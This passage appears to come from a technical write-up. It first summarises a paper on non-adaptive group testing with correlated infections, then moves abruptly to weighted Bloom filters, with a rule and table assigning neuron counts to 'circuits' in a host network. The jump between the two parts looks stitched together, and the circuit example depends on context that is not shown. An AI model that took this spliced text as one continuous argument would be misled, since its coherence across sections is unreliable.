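*Fundamental Limits of Non-Adaptive Group Testing With Markovian Correlation* (Ravi and Shomorony, 2025) considers people in a line whose infections tend to come in consecutive runs. For the same overall infection rate, the minimum number of tests falls in proportion to the average length of a run. Only this lower bound is useful, because the paper's proposed design, which is supposed to come within 44% of it, puts people from the same section of the line into almost exactly the same tests. This makes it very hard to tell an infected person from a healthy neighbour.

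### Frequent and rare circuits

Some circuits run much more often than others, and a Bloom filter can account for this by giving each item its own number of positions. Bruck, Gao and Jiang proposed such a weighted filter in 2006. In *Daisy Bloom Filters*, Bercea, Houen and Pagh (2022) found that its formula can give rarely queried items a negative number of positions. Rounding these numbers up to zero makes the total number of positions too large, and the filter may fill up with 1s.

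The corrected rule depends on an item's share p of all insertions, its share q of all queries, the acceptable false-positive rate F, and the number z of inserted items.

| Condition | Positions for the item |
|---|---|
| q ≤ Fp, or p > 1/z | 0 |
| Fp < q ≤ the smaller of p and F/z | log₂(q/(Fp)) |
| q > p and p ≤ F/z | log₂(1/F) |
| q > F/z and F/z < p ≤ 1/z | log₂(1/(zp)) |

In a host network, an insertion corresponds to a circuit running. The next layer checks every circuit on every input, so q is 1/557 for each circuit in the running example. With three active circuits and F = 1%, a circuit that runs no more often than average gets about seven neurons. One that runs ten times as often gets three or four, and one that runs 100 times as often gets none, so the host always treats it as active. Frequent circuits get fewer neurons because they would often fill part of the block and have fewer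 chances to be false positives.

The rule saves nothing if p equals q for every item. In a network, this would happen if false positives mattered in proportion to how often each circuit runs.

According to *A Bloom Filter Survey* (2021), a drawback of weighted filters is that they must calculate the number of positions before each query. A host network could store this number in its weights and biases, so it would not need an outside decoder. Weighting is still unsuitable for reading values, because the circuits that run most often would have the least redundancy and so the largest error from a single collision.
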